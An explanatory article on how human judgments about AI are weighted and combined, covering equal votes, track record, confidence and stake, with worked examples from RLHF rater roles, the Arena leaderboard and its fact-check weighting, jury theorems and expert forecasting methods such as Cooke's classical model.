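# Whose judgment counts for how much: equal votes, track record, confidence and stake in AI evaluation and feedback

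## What does it mean to weight a judgment about AI?

Developers, researchers and governments rely on human judgment to assess whether an AI system is useful and safe, and to predict what AI will be able to do next. One person's opinion rarely settles such a question, so they collect and combine many. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many people's judgments into one result. A person's weight is the number that determines how much their judgment affects that result.

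The three main kinds of judgment are preference labels, red-team reports and forecasts. A preference label records which of two AI answers a rater thinks is better. Given two chatbot answers about how to treat a mild burn, for example, a rater might pick the one that starts with cool running water. Developers train models on these labels, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. A red-team report describes a failure found by deliberately testing a system for harmful or faulty behaviour. For example, a tester might pose as a courier and get a shop's customer-service assistant to reveal a customer's home address. Developers use these reports to decide what to fix and whether to release the system. A forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as a 70% chance that a novel written by AI wins a major literary prize before 2030. Planners use forecasts to decide which rules and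 precautions they will need, and when.

Two formulas cover most of the ways to combine these. For judgments that are numbers, such as forecasts, the usual rule is the weighted mean. If person *i* gives the number *x* and has the weight *w*, the combined result is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Three forecasters who say 20%, 40% and 90% come out at 50% if they all have the same weight. Double the third forecaster's weight and the result rises to 60%. For judgments that are choices, such as preference labels, the counterpart is the weighted majority. Add up the weights of everyone who chose A, and A wins if

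$$\sum_{i \text{ chose } A} w_i > \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{all } i} w_i$$

With more than two options, there may be no majority, and the option with the largest total weight usually wins. Someone has to turn a red-team report into a severity score or a yes-or-no verdict before applying either formula, because the report itself is neither a number nor a choice.

### Where weights come from

The simplest basis for weighting judgments is one person, one vote. A second is track record, meaning a person's measured accuracy on earlier questions whose answers are now known. A third is confidence, meaning how sure people are of their judgment, usually by their own account. The remaining two are both called "stake", which causes confusion.

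"Stake" can mean how much a person stands to gain or lose from the decision (affected stake) or how much money or reputation they risk on being right (posted stake). For example, a nurse has an affected stake if her hospital is about to install an AI system that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and a trader has a posted stake if they have bet 500 pounds that the system will pass its trial. It is fair to listen to the nurse because she will have to work with the system every day, even if she is poor at predicting how well it will perform. The trader's judgment is worth hearing as evidence, because people who lose money when they are wrong have a reason to check their facts and to avoid betting when they have none. Neither argument supports the other person, since the nurse may have nothing to bet and the trader may never set foot in the hospital. Which of them should count for more depends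 on whether the judgments are used as evidence about a fact or as votes on what should be done.

Work on AI training has dealt with the first sense more than the second. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from a "stakeholder population" of everyone an AI system will affect, and treats the people who give feedback as a stand-in for it.

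A forecaster's track record is commonly measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, because any shift away from it raises their expected score by the square of that shift. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they say 100% to sound decisive.

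### The same five judgments, different winners

Suppose a benefits office must choose among three drafts, A, B and C, of its chatbot's answer to people who want to appeal a refused claim. Five raters each pick a draft and rate how sure they are from 0 to 10. Some of the raters are appealing refused claims themselves. A later trial will show which draft leads to the fewest missed deadlines, and the raters can bet on their choice.

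| Rater | Choice | Equal weight | Confidence (0–10) | Affected stake (pounds a month in own appeal) | Posted stake (pounds bet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | 1 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| Tom | A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Wei | A | 1 | 3 | 100 | 5 |
| Olu | B | 1 | 9 | 100 | 4 |
| Rosa | C | 1 | 5 | 600 | 8 |
| **Winner** | | **A** | **B** | **C** | **A** |

The five raters' votes stay the same throughout. With equal weights, A wins with three votes, and B and C get one each. With confidence weights, B leads with 9, against 8 for A and 5 for C. With weights based on affected stake, Rosa alone decides the result, because her 600 pounds are more than the other four raters' stakes combined. With weights based on posted stake, A wins again.

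Even after choosing a basis for weight, somebody has to decide how to convert a rater's confidence, or a sum of money, into a weight, and a harmless-looking conversion can change the winner. Suppose the office worries that a rater who answers 0 would not count, so it adds one point to everybody's confidence. A now beats B by 11 to 10.

Weights are only one part of an aggregation rule. When people rank the options instead of naming a favourite, different rules can pick different winners even if every vote counts equally. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 equally weighted voters and three options. Under the Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices, A wins. Ranked pairs compares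 the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method discards the narrowest of these results (A over B, by 12 to 11), and B wins.

### From scattered choices to a score

In the benefits office everyone judged the same three drafts. People who judge AI systems mostly do not have that luxury. One compares model X with model Y, another compares Y with Z, and nobody sees all of them. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such scattered choices into one score per answer or per AI model. If A has the score *s*<sub>A</sub> and B the score *s*<sub>B</sub>, then

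$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%. In practice, analysts start with the choices and use a computer to search for the scores that make those choices most probable.

Leaderboards usually rescale the scores to resemble Elo ratings, which rank chess players. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a ranking site for generative models, gives an example on the chess scale in which a model rated 1200 has a 64% chance of beating one rated 1100.

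*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out three of the formula's assumptions. The comparisons must be an unbiased sample. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. And a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other. The formula also ignores who cast each vote, so it cannot distinguish lasting disagreement between people from noise. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the fitted scores are the same as if every person picked A six times in ten.

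### How the labels train a model

The same formula does a second job inside AI companies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on preference labels so that it gives answers of the kind people prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version into four steps:

1. Raters compare or rank several answers from the model, by some criterion such as harmlessness.
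2. If more than one rater judged the same answer, the designers combine the judgments, for instance by majority.
3. The designers train a reward model, a second model that predicts from the labels how well people will like any given answer.
4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Weights become explicit at the second step. If three out of five raters call an answer harmful, the designers can pass on "harmful" or "60% harmful". The first option gives the two dissenters no influence on the result. Coyne adds that some purposes may call for extra weighting by group when a minority of raters has very different preferences from the majority.

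Often, though, there is nothing to combine at the second step. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that in reward modelling each pair of answers typically gets a single comparison. The combining then happens at the third step, when the designers fit one reward model to labels from many people. Conitzer and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and describe it as opaque or flawed. A rater who supplies a thousand labels will generally influence the reward model more than one who supplies ten, even if nobody decided that they should.

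### Arena

The best-known public use of preference labels is Arena (called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, until January 2026), a website that ranks AI models by blind votes. It began as a PhD research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types in a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the official ranking. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that the site asks for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because it is hard to get so many users to grade by the same standard. The votes go into a Bradley–Terry model, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

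By 22 November 2026, Arena's ranking for text chat rested on 9,241,799 votes about 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Published accounts of the scale differ, but under either of the two below, a seven-point lead means a winning chance of 51% or a little less. *ArtifactArena* (2026) describes the chess scale, used for a different contest, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance of winning. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) puts the chance for the same gap on Arena at only 73%, which fits a technical post by Arena on how it rescales its scores. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model in March 2025, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each score and treats models whose ranges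 overlap as tied.

These votes have commercial consequences. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the site and that its paid evaluation service has reached 100 million dollars in annualized revenue. Arena also shares some of the feedback with developers, so a vote can end up as training data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows why developers want the votes, though several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

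### Equal weights are weights too

Giving everyone the same weight is still a choice of weights, with every *w* in the formulas set to 1, and it needs a defence like any other choice. On a question of fact, the defence is that the judges are about equally accurate, or that nobody can measure the differences well enough to use them. On a question of what to do, the defence is that everyone has an equal claim to a say. Whether either defence holds depends on the case.

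Equal weighting can apply to votes or to people. Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like and counts every vote, so someone who votes 200 times has 200 times the influence of someone who votes once. This rule is label-weighted, meaning that every judgment has the same influence. Under a person-weighted rule, every person has the same total influence, so each of those 200 votes would count 1/200 as much as the other person's single vote. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published in early 2024, 90,051 users had produced 243,329 conversations, an average of 2.7 each, but a small group could still have cast many of the votes.

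Arena already gives votes unequal weights, for reasons that concern the models rather than the voters. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, and Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. If one pair comes up four times as often as another, each vote on it counts a quarter as much. Until December 2023, the site also weighted votes by time, because it used the Elo method, which updates ratings after every contest so that recent results matter more. In its update *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explained that it switched to Bradley–Terry because most AI models, unlike chess players, do not change between contests, so the order of the votes should not matter.

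People who are never asked for their judgment get a weight of zero, which is the easiest weight to overlook. In Arena's early data, 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. RLHF projects have hired many of their raters through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. A project can weight all of those raters equally and still give no weight to most of the people who will use the model.

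## Are the judgments evidence about a fact, or votes on what should be done?

Leaving most future users out of a rater pool does harm only in some projects. Raters who check whether a chatbot quotes the right dose of a medicine need to know about doses, and a cross-section of the public would do the job worse. But if raters are deciding whether the chatbot should take a position on who won a disputed election, the public can fairly complain about not being asked.

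Coyne explains the difference by distinguishing three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every answer. They should label as the designers would, and designers who think a label is wrong can change it. Coyne's clearest example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they treated less than 75% agreement with their own labels as a reason to reject a candidate rater.

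In the evidence role, raters tell designers something they did not know, either about the world, such as whether a dose is safe, or about people, such as whether most users would find a joke offensive. Ignoring such a judgment is a mistake of reasoning, like ignoring a thermometer. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant here, because Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter the workers by how often they agreed.

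Raters in the authority role settle the question. A judgment counts because of who gave it, and the designers have a reason to act on it even if they are still convinced it is wrong. Voters on the losing side of an election accept the result for much the same reason.

A rater's role affects how a project should pick its raters, check their work and combine their labels. The table summarizes Coyne's recommendations and splits the evidence role in two.

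| Role | Whom to pick | How to check them | How to combine their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare their labels with the designers' own, or with one another's | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | See how far they agree with one another | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about what people think | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither check fits | Keep the percentages |
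| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither check fits | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Designers often use agreement between raters as a test of quality without asking whether the raters are giving evidence about a fact or voting. Low agreement about whether a dose is safe is a warning, because at least one of the raters must be wrong. But if raters disagree about whether a joke is offensive, their disagreement may be what the project set out to measure, and dropping the dissenters would then falsify the result.

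Vague instructions cause trouble before the judgments are even weighted. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which, as Coyne points out, leaves a rater to guess whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own conscience. Raters who guess differently are answering different questions, and weighting their labels can't fix that.

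### When there is a right answer

The mathematics of weighting people by skill starts with the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number *n* of people answer the same yes-or-no question. Each has the same chance *p* of being right, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake gives no hint about whether the next person has made one too. The chance that the majority is right is then

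$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

The sum adds the chances of every outcome in which more than half of the group is right. If *p* is above one half, the result rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. Raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time in a group of five, 85% in a group of 25 and 98% in a group of 101. If *p* is below one half, the result falls toward zero as the group grows. A majority of 101 raters who are each right 40% of the time is correct about 2% of the time.

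Condorcet's voters are all equally good. For voters who differ, Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found that the best rule is a weighted majority. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, set out the same result. Each person's weight should be

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

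A rater's odds of being right are the chance that they are right divided by the chance that they are wrong. A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by the rater's own odds, and each vote against it divides them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the calculation becomes a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is the logarithm of their odds. With natural logarithms, a rater who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. A rater who guesses at random gets zero. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote for A is evidence for B.

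Five raters are checking whether a chatbot's answer contains a factual error. One, the expert, is right 90% of the time, and the other four are each right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right 78.6% of the time. This is the chance that the expert and at least two others are right (0.9 × 0.8208) plus the chance that the expert is wrong and at least three others are right (0.1 × 0.4752). Under the optimal rule, the four ordinary raters have a combined weight of 1.62, which is less than the expert's 2.20. The expert therefore decides every case, and the group is right 90% of the time. It would take six ordinary raters, all agreeing, to overrule the expert.

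That gain of 11 points depends on knowing who the expert is. If the project mistakes one of the 60% raters for the expert, its accuracy falls to 60%, well below what it would have got by counting heads. Let *q* be the chance that the project picks the right person. Following that person beats equal votes when

$$0.9q + 0.6(1-q) > 0.786$$

which means that *q* must be above about 62%. Picking somebody at random gives 20%.

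A compromise works better when the project is unsure who the expert is. If the presumed expert gets three votes and everyone else gets one, the group is right 89.0% of the time when the project has picked the right person and 67.4% of the time when it has not. This rule beats equal votes once *q* passes 52%. Letting one person decide beats the compromise only when the project is more than 88% sure of its choice. Forecasting research offers the most evidence on how well a track record can provide that much certainty.

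The formula gives each person a weight that depends only on their own accuracy, but the power that weight carries depends on who else is voting. Shapley and Grofman take three judges who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best rule is to follow the 70% judge and ignore the other two. If the weakest judge improves from 55% to 65%, the best rule becomes a majority vote with equal weights, which is right 71.9% of the time. They also show that mediocre judges can be useful alongside good ones. In a group with two experts at 90% and three judges at 60%, an equal-weight majority is right 87.7% of the time, and one expert alone is right 90% of the time. The optimal weights reach 92.7%, because the experts decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they disagree.

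All of these figures assume that raters make errors independently, which real raters seldom do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who have never met can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned to think about the subject in the same way. AI raters often work from one set of guidelines and may check claims against the same top search result. If the four 60% raters all rely on one web page and therefore always agree, they outvote the expert whenever they disagree with the expert, and the equal majority is right only 60% of the time. In that extreme case, following the presumed expert is never worse than taking an equal vote, even if the project has picked the wrong person.

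Hiring more people does not correct shared errors, because a larger group that relies on a misleading source is still misled. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people whose judgments move together as a bloc. The project finds the best rule for combining the judgments within the bloc, estimates the bloc's overall accuracy, and gives it a single weight based on that estimate. They also note that if one answer was more likely from the start, the other should need more than a bare majority of the weight to win.

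### When people want different things

Nitzan and Paroush assume that people share a goal and differ only in how well they can identify the best way to reach it, as the heads of a firm's three departments might. Without a shared goal, *p*, the probability that a person chooses correctly, has no clear meaning. If two raters disagree about whether a chatbot should offer its own opinion on abortion, no later check will show which was right.

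Where there is no correct answer, Shapley and Grofman suggest defining one as whatever a majority of an infinitely large population would choose. That works for estimating public opinion, but it causes a problem when used to set weights. A rater's accuracy becomes how often they side with the majority, so someone who usually sides with the minority has an accuracy below one half and a negative weight, which means their vote would count in favour of the option they opposed.

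The classic result on choosing between two options without a right answer is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists its four conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every possible pattern of votes.
- If voters swap ballots with one another, the result stays the same (anonymity).
- If everybody reverses their vote, the result reverses too (neutrality).
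- If some people switch to an option, the switch never hurts it, and it is enough to break a tie (positive responsiveness).

Majority rule with equal votes is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Unequal weights break anonymity. Requiring two thirds of raters to approve before a chatbot may discuss a topic breaks neutrality, because it favours not discussing it.

May's theorem cannot justify equal votes to anyone who thinks some people should have more say, because its anonymity condition already assumes that they should not. The case for anonymity has to come from political philosophy. The argument is roughly that when a decision binds everybody, people who oppose it have a reason to accept it if they had as much say as anyone else. If a neighbour's vote counts double, the neighbour has a power over them that they do not have over the neighbour. Knowing more does not justify that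 power, just as knowing more about salt does not give a dietitian the right to choose her patients' dinner.

Coyne adds that people have more reason to accept majority decisions when a group votes often and on many issues, because those who lose today may win tomorrow. This reason doesn't apply to a minority that loses every time. A more practical argument for majority rule is that it disappoints the fewest people, but if some people have much more at stake than others, weighting votes by stake would produce more total benefit.

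However, paid raters are not elected, and the company that hired them can dismiss them. It is hard to see why five of them should decide anything for millions of users, even if their votes count equally. Coyne agrees that a lone rater has no authority merely because of the job, but argues that a group of raters can acquire it on two conditions. The group must be randomly selected from the general population or representative of it, as in proposals to choose legislators by lot, and the company must agree to be bound by the group's decisions. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". The company can set it up itself, since governments also create independent agencies and then leave them to make decisions.

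This answers the objection in principle but concedes most of it in practice. A pool that a company hires through a labour platform is unlikely to meet the first condition, and a company that overrules its raters whenever it disagrees with them fails the second. Coyne also warns that a company could advertise that it defers to its raters while controlling who they are and what they do, and so appear to have passed on responsibility that it still has.

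The first condition also doesn't specify which population the raters should represent. Even a perfectly representative sample of Americans would not represent the people who use a chatbot in India well.

### Judgments of harm

Harm is the hardest case for Coyne's scheme, because a rater who calls an answer harmful is usually judging both how dangerous it is and whether a chatbot should give it. For example, an answer might explain how to fast for five days before a wedding. Lena thinks that 1 in 100 people who followed it would need medical help, and that a chatbot should refuse to take that risk. Omar thinks the figure is 1 in 10, but believes that adults may do as they like once they know the danger. When the project asks whether the answer is harmful, Lena says yes and Omar says no, even though his estimate of the risk is ten times hers.

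No weighting of those two labels gives a sensible result. If Omar is a doctor and the project gives him extra weight for his medical skill, it also gives extra weight to his views on personal freedom. If the project counts both raters equally, it ignores what he knows about fasting.

Coyne argues that a rater cannot both have authority and be an extension of the designers, because authority requires independence from them. The roles of extension and evidence also usually conflict, since raters cannot aim at both the truth and the designers' opinion of it unless the designers want only the truth. Evidence and authority can be combined. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who observes that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen by lot. Even so, a rater who has to both seek the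 truth and speak for a community may feel torn.

Coyne proposes splitting the question and giving each part its own raters and its own rule for combining their judgments. In the fasting case, doctors would estimate the risk, and the project could weight their estimates by their past accuracy. A representative panel would then see the combined estimate and decide, with equal votes, whether a chatbot should answer at that level of risk. If somebody also complained that the answer mocked fat people, a sample of the public could say whether they found it offensive, and the project would keep the percentage who did as the result.

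The division is not entirely clean, because the doctors need to know whether a day of dizziness counts as an injury, which is partly a question of values. Separate sets of raters also cost more. The project must still decide how much each set of results should count towards the model's training. Coyne admits this and suggests asking the same question about that trade-off, namely whether the designers, experts or the public should settle it.

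Some philosophers hold that moral questions have right answers too. On that view, even the panel's vote is evidence, and better moral judges should get more weight. In practice, they are hard to identify. A project can test doctors' judgments against what happens to patients, but it has no answer key for how much risk an adult should be free to take. It could estimate *p* only by choosing someone to mark the answers, and that person's moral views would then decide who gets the extra weight.

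### Expert prompts and fact checks on Arena

Visitors to Arena say only which answer they prefer, so a vote can reflect what a person knows, what they like, or both.

In November 2025 the site introduced a ranking called Arena Expert. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it selects prompts by how specific they are and how much reasoning they involve. About 5.5% of prompts qualify, compared with about a third for an older category called Hard. The selection does not check voters' credentials, so a teenager's vote on a pasted exam question may count towards the ranking, while a physicist's vote on two recipes does not. The name, however, suggests that experts do the voting, and so do some of the company's own descriptions. Arena's help page refers to prompts "created by expert contributors", and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis from December 2025, refers to prompts "from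 expert users".

The choice of prompts strongly affects the results. In LMArena's analysis of 139 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level in the general ranking, with 1,460 and 1,465 points, but on expert prompts Opus had 1,545 and Grok 1,440. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models scored 9 points lower.

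LMArena attributes the wider gaps to the higher standards of expert users. The gaps could just as well come from the prompts, because a hard question can expose a weakness that an easy one doesn't, whoever is voting. To separate the two explanations, experts and other people would have to vote on the same pairs of answers.

Since September 2025, Arena has removed the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the grounds that such votes are arbitrary and unrelated to the quality of the answers. The log-odds formula likewise gives zero weight to anyone who guesses. Excluding arbitrary votes makes sense only if the votes are evidence, since an election official could not reject a ballot on the grounds that the voter had tossed a coin.

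The other addition, which Arena launched on 14 July 2026, brings in fact-checking. Arena explains that checking claims by hand is slow, so people's votes may not reflect accuracy, and that AI models are increasingly better at it than people. The method has four steps:

1. Arena takes a random sample of contests and extracts the individual claims in each answer that a web search could settle. The US president's age qualifies, but a claim that the president is doing a good job does not.
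2. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena then corrects these estimates using a set of claims that it has already verified.
3. The answer with the higher average probability wins the contest on facts, and a bigger gap makes for a stronger win. If only one of the two answers contains checkable claims, the result is a tie if they are true on the whole and a loss for that answer if they are false.
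4. Arena looks for the set of scores that best fits both the human votes and the results on facts.

Apart from a small technical correction, the last step amounts to choosing the scores *s* that minimise

$$L(s) = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(s) + w\,L_{\text{facts}}(s)$$

Each *L* measures how badly the scores fit one kind of result, and *w* is the weight on facts. Arena sets *w* to 25% by default, but at launch visitors had to turn the option on.

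The agents checked more than 2 million claims, from about 130,000 contests in ordinary text chat and 40,000 between models that can search the web. They judged 87% of the claims in text chat to be true. More popular models were only slightly more accurate, which supports Arena's worry that votes are a weak guide to the facts. As *w* rises, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models hold steady or gain, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models hold steady or lose. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop heavily.

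The fact checks also have weaknesses. Because Arena averages over claims, a wrong date lowers an answer's score as much as a wrong dose. An answer with one safe claim also scores higher than an answer with nine true claims and one false one, and Arena relies on the human votes to penalise answers that leave things out to avoid errors. The agents may also miss the same kinds of errors as the models they check. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, although this finding is about preferences and may not apply to fact-checking.

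The 25% cannot come from the log-odds formula, because that formula combines judgments about the same question, and here the votes and the fact checks address different ones. Arena says it wants to make it practically impossible for a model to reach first place if it has poor accuracy, or if it never errs but helps no one. How much accuracy should count relative to everything else people like in an answer is a question of values, and for now the company has decided it for everyone. A hospital choosing a model might want a much higher figure than someone who mostly asks for poems.

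## Does a good track record earn a forecaster more weight?

The log-odds formula for weighting people by skill assumes that each person's accuracy is known, but a real project has to estimate it from a limited number of earlier answers, some of them lucky. Forecasting researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because most forecasts can eventually be checked against an outcome. They have found that a plain average of everyone's forecasts often does as well as a carefully weighted one.

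### Why the simple average is hard to beat

An average of several forecasts is accurate because their errors partly cancel. Suppose a data centre will end up costing 5 billion pounds. One forecaster says 7 billion and another says 4 billion. They miss by 2 billion and 1 billion, but their average of 5.5 billion misses by only half a billion. If *n* forecasters make independent errors that lean neither high nor low, and each forecaster's expected squared error is σ², the expected squared error of their average is σ²/*n*.

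The median, or middle forecast, brings a similar benefit and is much less sensitive to wild guesses. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, publishes a "community prediction" for each question, which is the median of all forecasts with more weight on recent ones. The community prediction has come in the top ten over every two-year period since 2016 when ranked on the site's leaderboard as if it were a person.

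If some forecasters are better than others, an average that gives them more weight should beat a simple average. In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the ideal weights. When errors are independent, each forecaster's weight should be proportional to 1 divided by their average squared error. But the simple average has proved hard to beat in practice, as *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) points out. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that estimating the weights introduces errors that equal weights avoid.

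A small example shows the trade-off. Asha and Bill estimate the same quantity, with independent errors that lean neither way. Asha's squared error averages 1 and Bill's averages 2. If Asha gets the weight *w* and Bill gets the rest, the squared error of the combined estimate averages

$$V(w) = w^2 \times 1 + (1-w)^2 \times 2$$

The best choice is *w* = 2/3, which gives 0.67. Equal weights give 0.75, and so does *w* = 5/6, so a project that gives Asha more than 5/6 of the weight does worse than one that counts the two equally. If the errors follow a bell curve, a record of about seven questions is enough for estimated weights to beat equal ones on average. So few are enough because the gap between Asha and Bill is large. If Bill's squared error averages 1.2 instead, the project needs about 120 questions, and even perfect weights would improve on the simple average by less than 1%.

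### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in the 1980s for panels of experts who have no usable record. It creates one by setting them an exam. Cooke called it the classical model, and scientists have since used it to judge volcanic hazards on Montserrat and to estimate for the World Health Organization how much disease comes from food. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how it works:

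1. The analyst writes calibration questions, also called seed questions, from the experts' own field. The experts do not know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, panels of 4 to 21 experts answered between 7 and 17 of these.
2. For each question, an expert typically gives three numbers: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one (50%) and a high one (95%).
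3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, meaning how well these percentages match what happened on the seed questions.
4. The analyst also scores information, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower.
5. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get zero, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best.
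6. On the questions that matter, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions.

The accuracy score in the third step works as follows. An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s*<sub>k</sub> the share of true answers that fell in band *k*, and *p*<sub>k</sub> the share that should have, the score is

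$$P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

where χ²<sub>3</sub> is a standard statistical distribution. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Take ten seed questions. An expert whose true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the bands scores 0.83. An overconfident expert, with three answers below the low number and three above the high one, might have 3, 2, 2 and 3, which scores 0.0018. Information scores vary far less, so accuracy does most of the work in setting the weights. Within a panel, the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

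In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) gives a reason for not using the Brier score. Cooke imagines two people, here called Kim and Lars, who each forecast rain for 1,000 days and use each of ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, on 100 days. It rains on 5% of the days when Kim says 5%, on 15% of the days when Kim says 15%, and so on. It never rains when Lars says less than 50%, and it always rains when Lars says more. Lars's probabilities are badly off, yet Lars has the better Brier score, 0.08 to Kim's 0.17. Cooke counts this against the Brier score, but somebody deciding whether to take an umbrella would surely rather listen to Lars.

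### Testing the weights on new questions

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies when the analysts tested them on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. This test favors performance weights, because they give more weight to the experts who did well on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on other questions, and whether it gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly.

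Clemen removed one seed question at a time, computed the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied that the test is biased, because removing a question also removes the credit that experts earned by answering it well. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, so both have the same weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.

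In his own test, Cooke split the seed questions in half and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons, but these came from only 13 panels, so they are weaker evidence than 26 separate panels would be. Colson and Cooke then tried every 80/20 split of each study's seed questions, setting the weights on the 80% and testing them on the 20%. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42 of the studies.

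These wins come from narrower ranges. On new questions, the weighted forecasts had slightly lower statistical accuracy than the equally weighted ones, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. But they were much more informative, and the method multiplies the scores for accuracy and informativeness. Cooke and colleagues think the trade is worthwhile because doubling the information roughly halves the width of a 90% range, though a safety regulator who cares most about surprises might disagree.

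A simpler test is how close a forecast comes to the truth. Colson and Cooke cite a reanalysis of older studies in which the weighted forecast's middle value came closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, many of them drawn repeatedly from the same studies. Cooke mentions an earlier experiment that found no significant difference.

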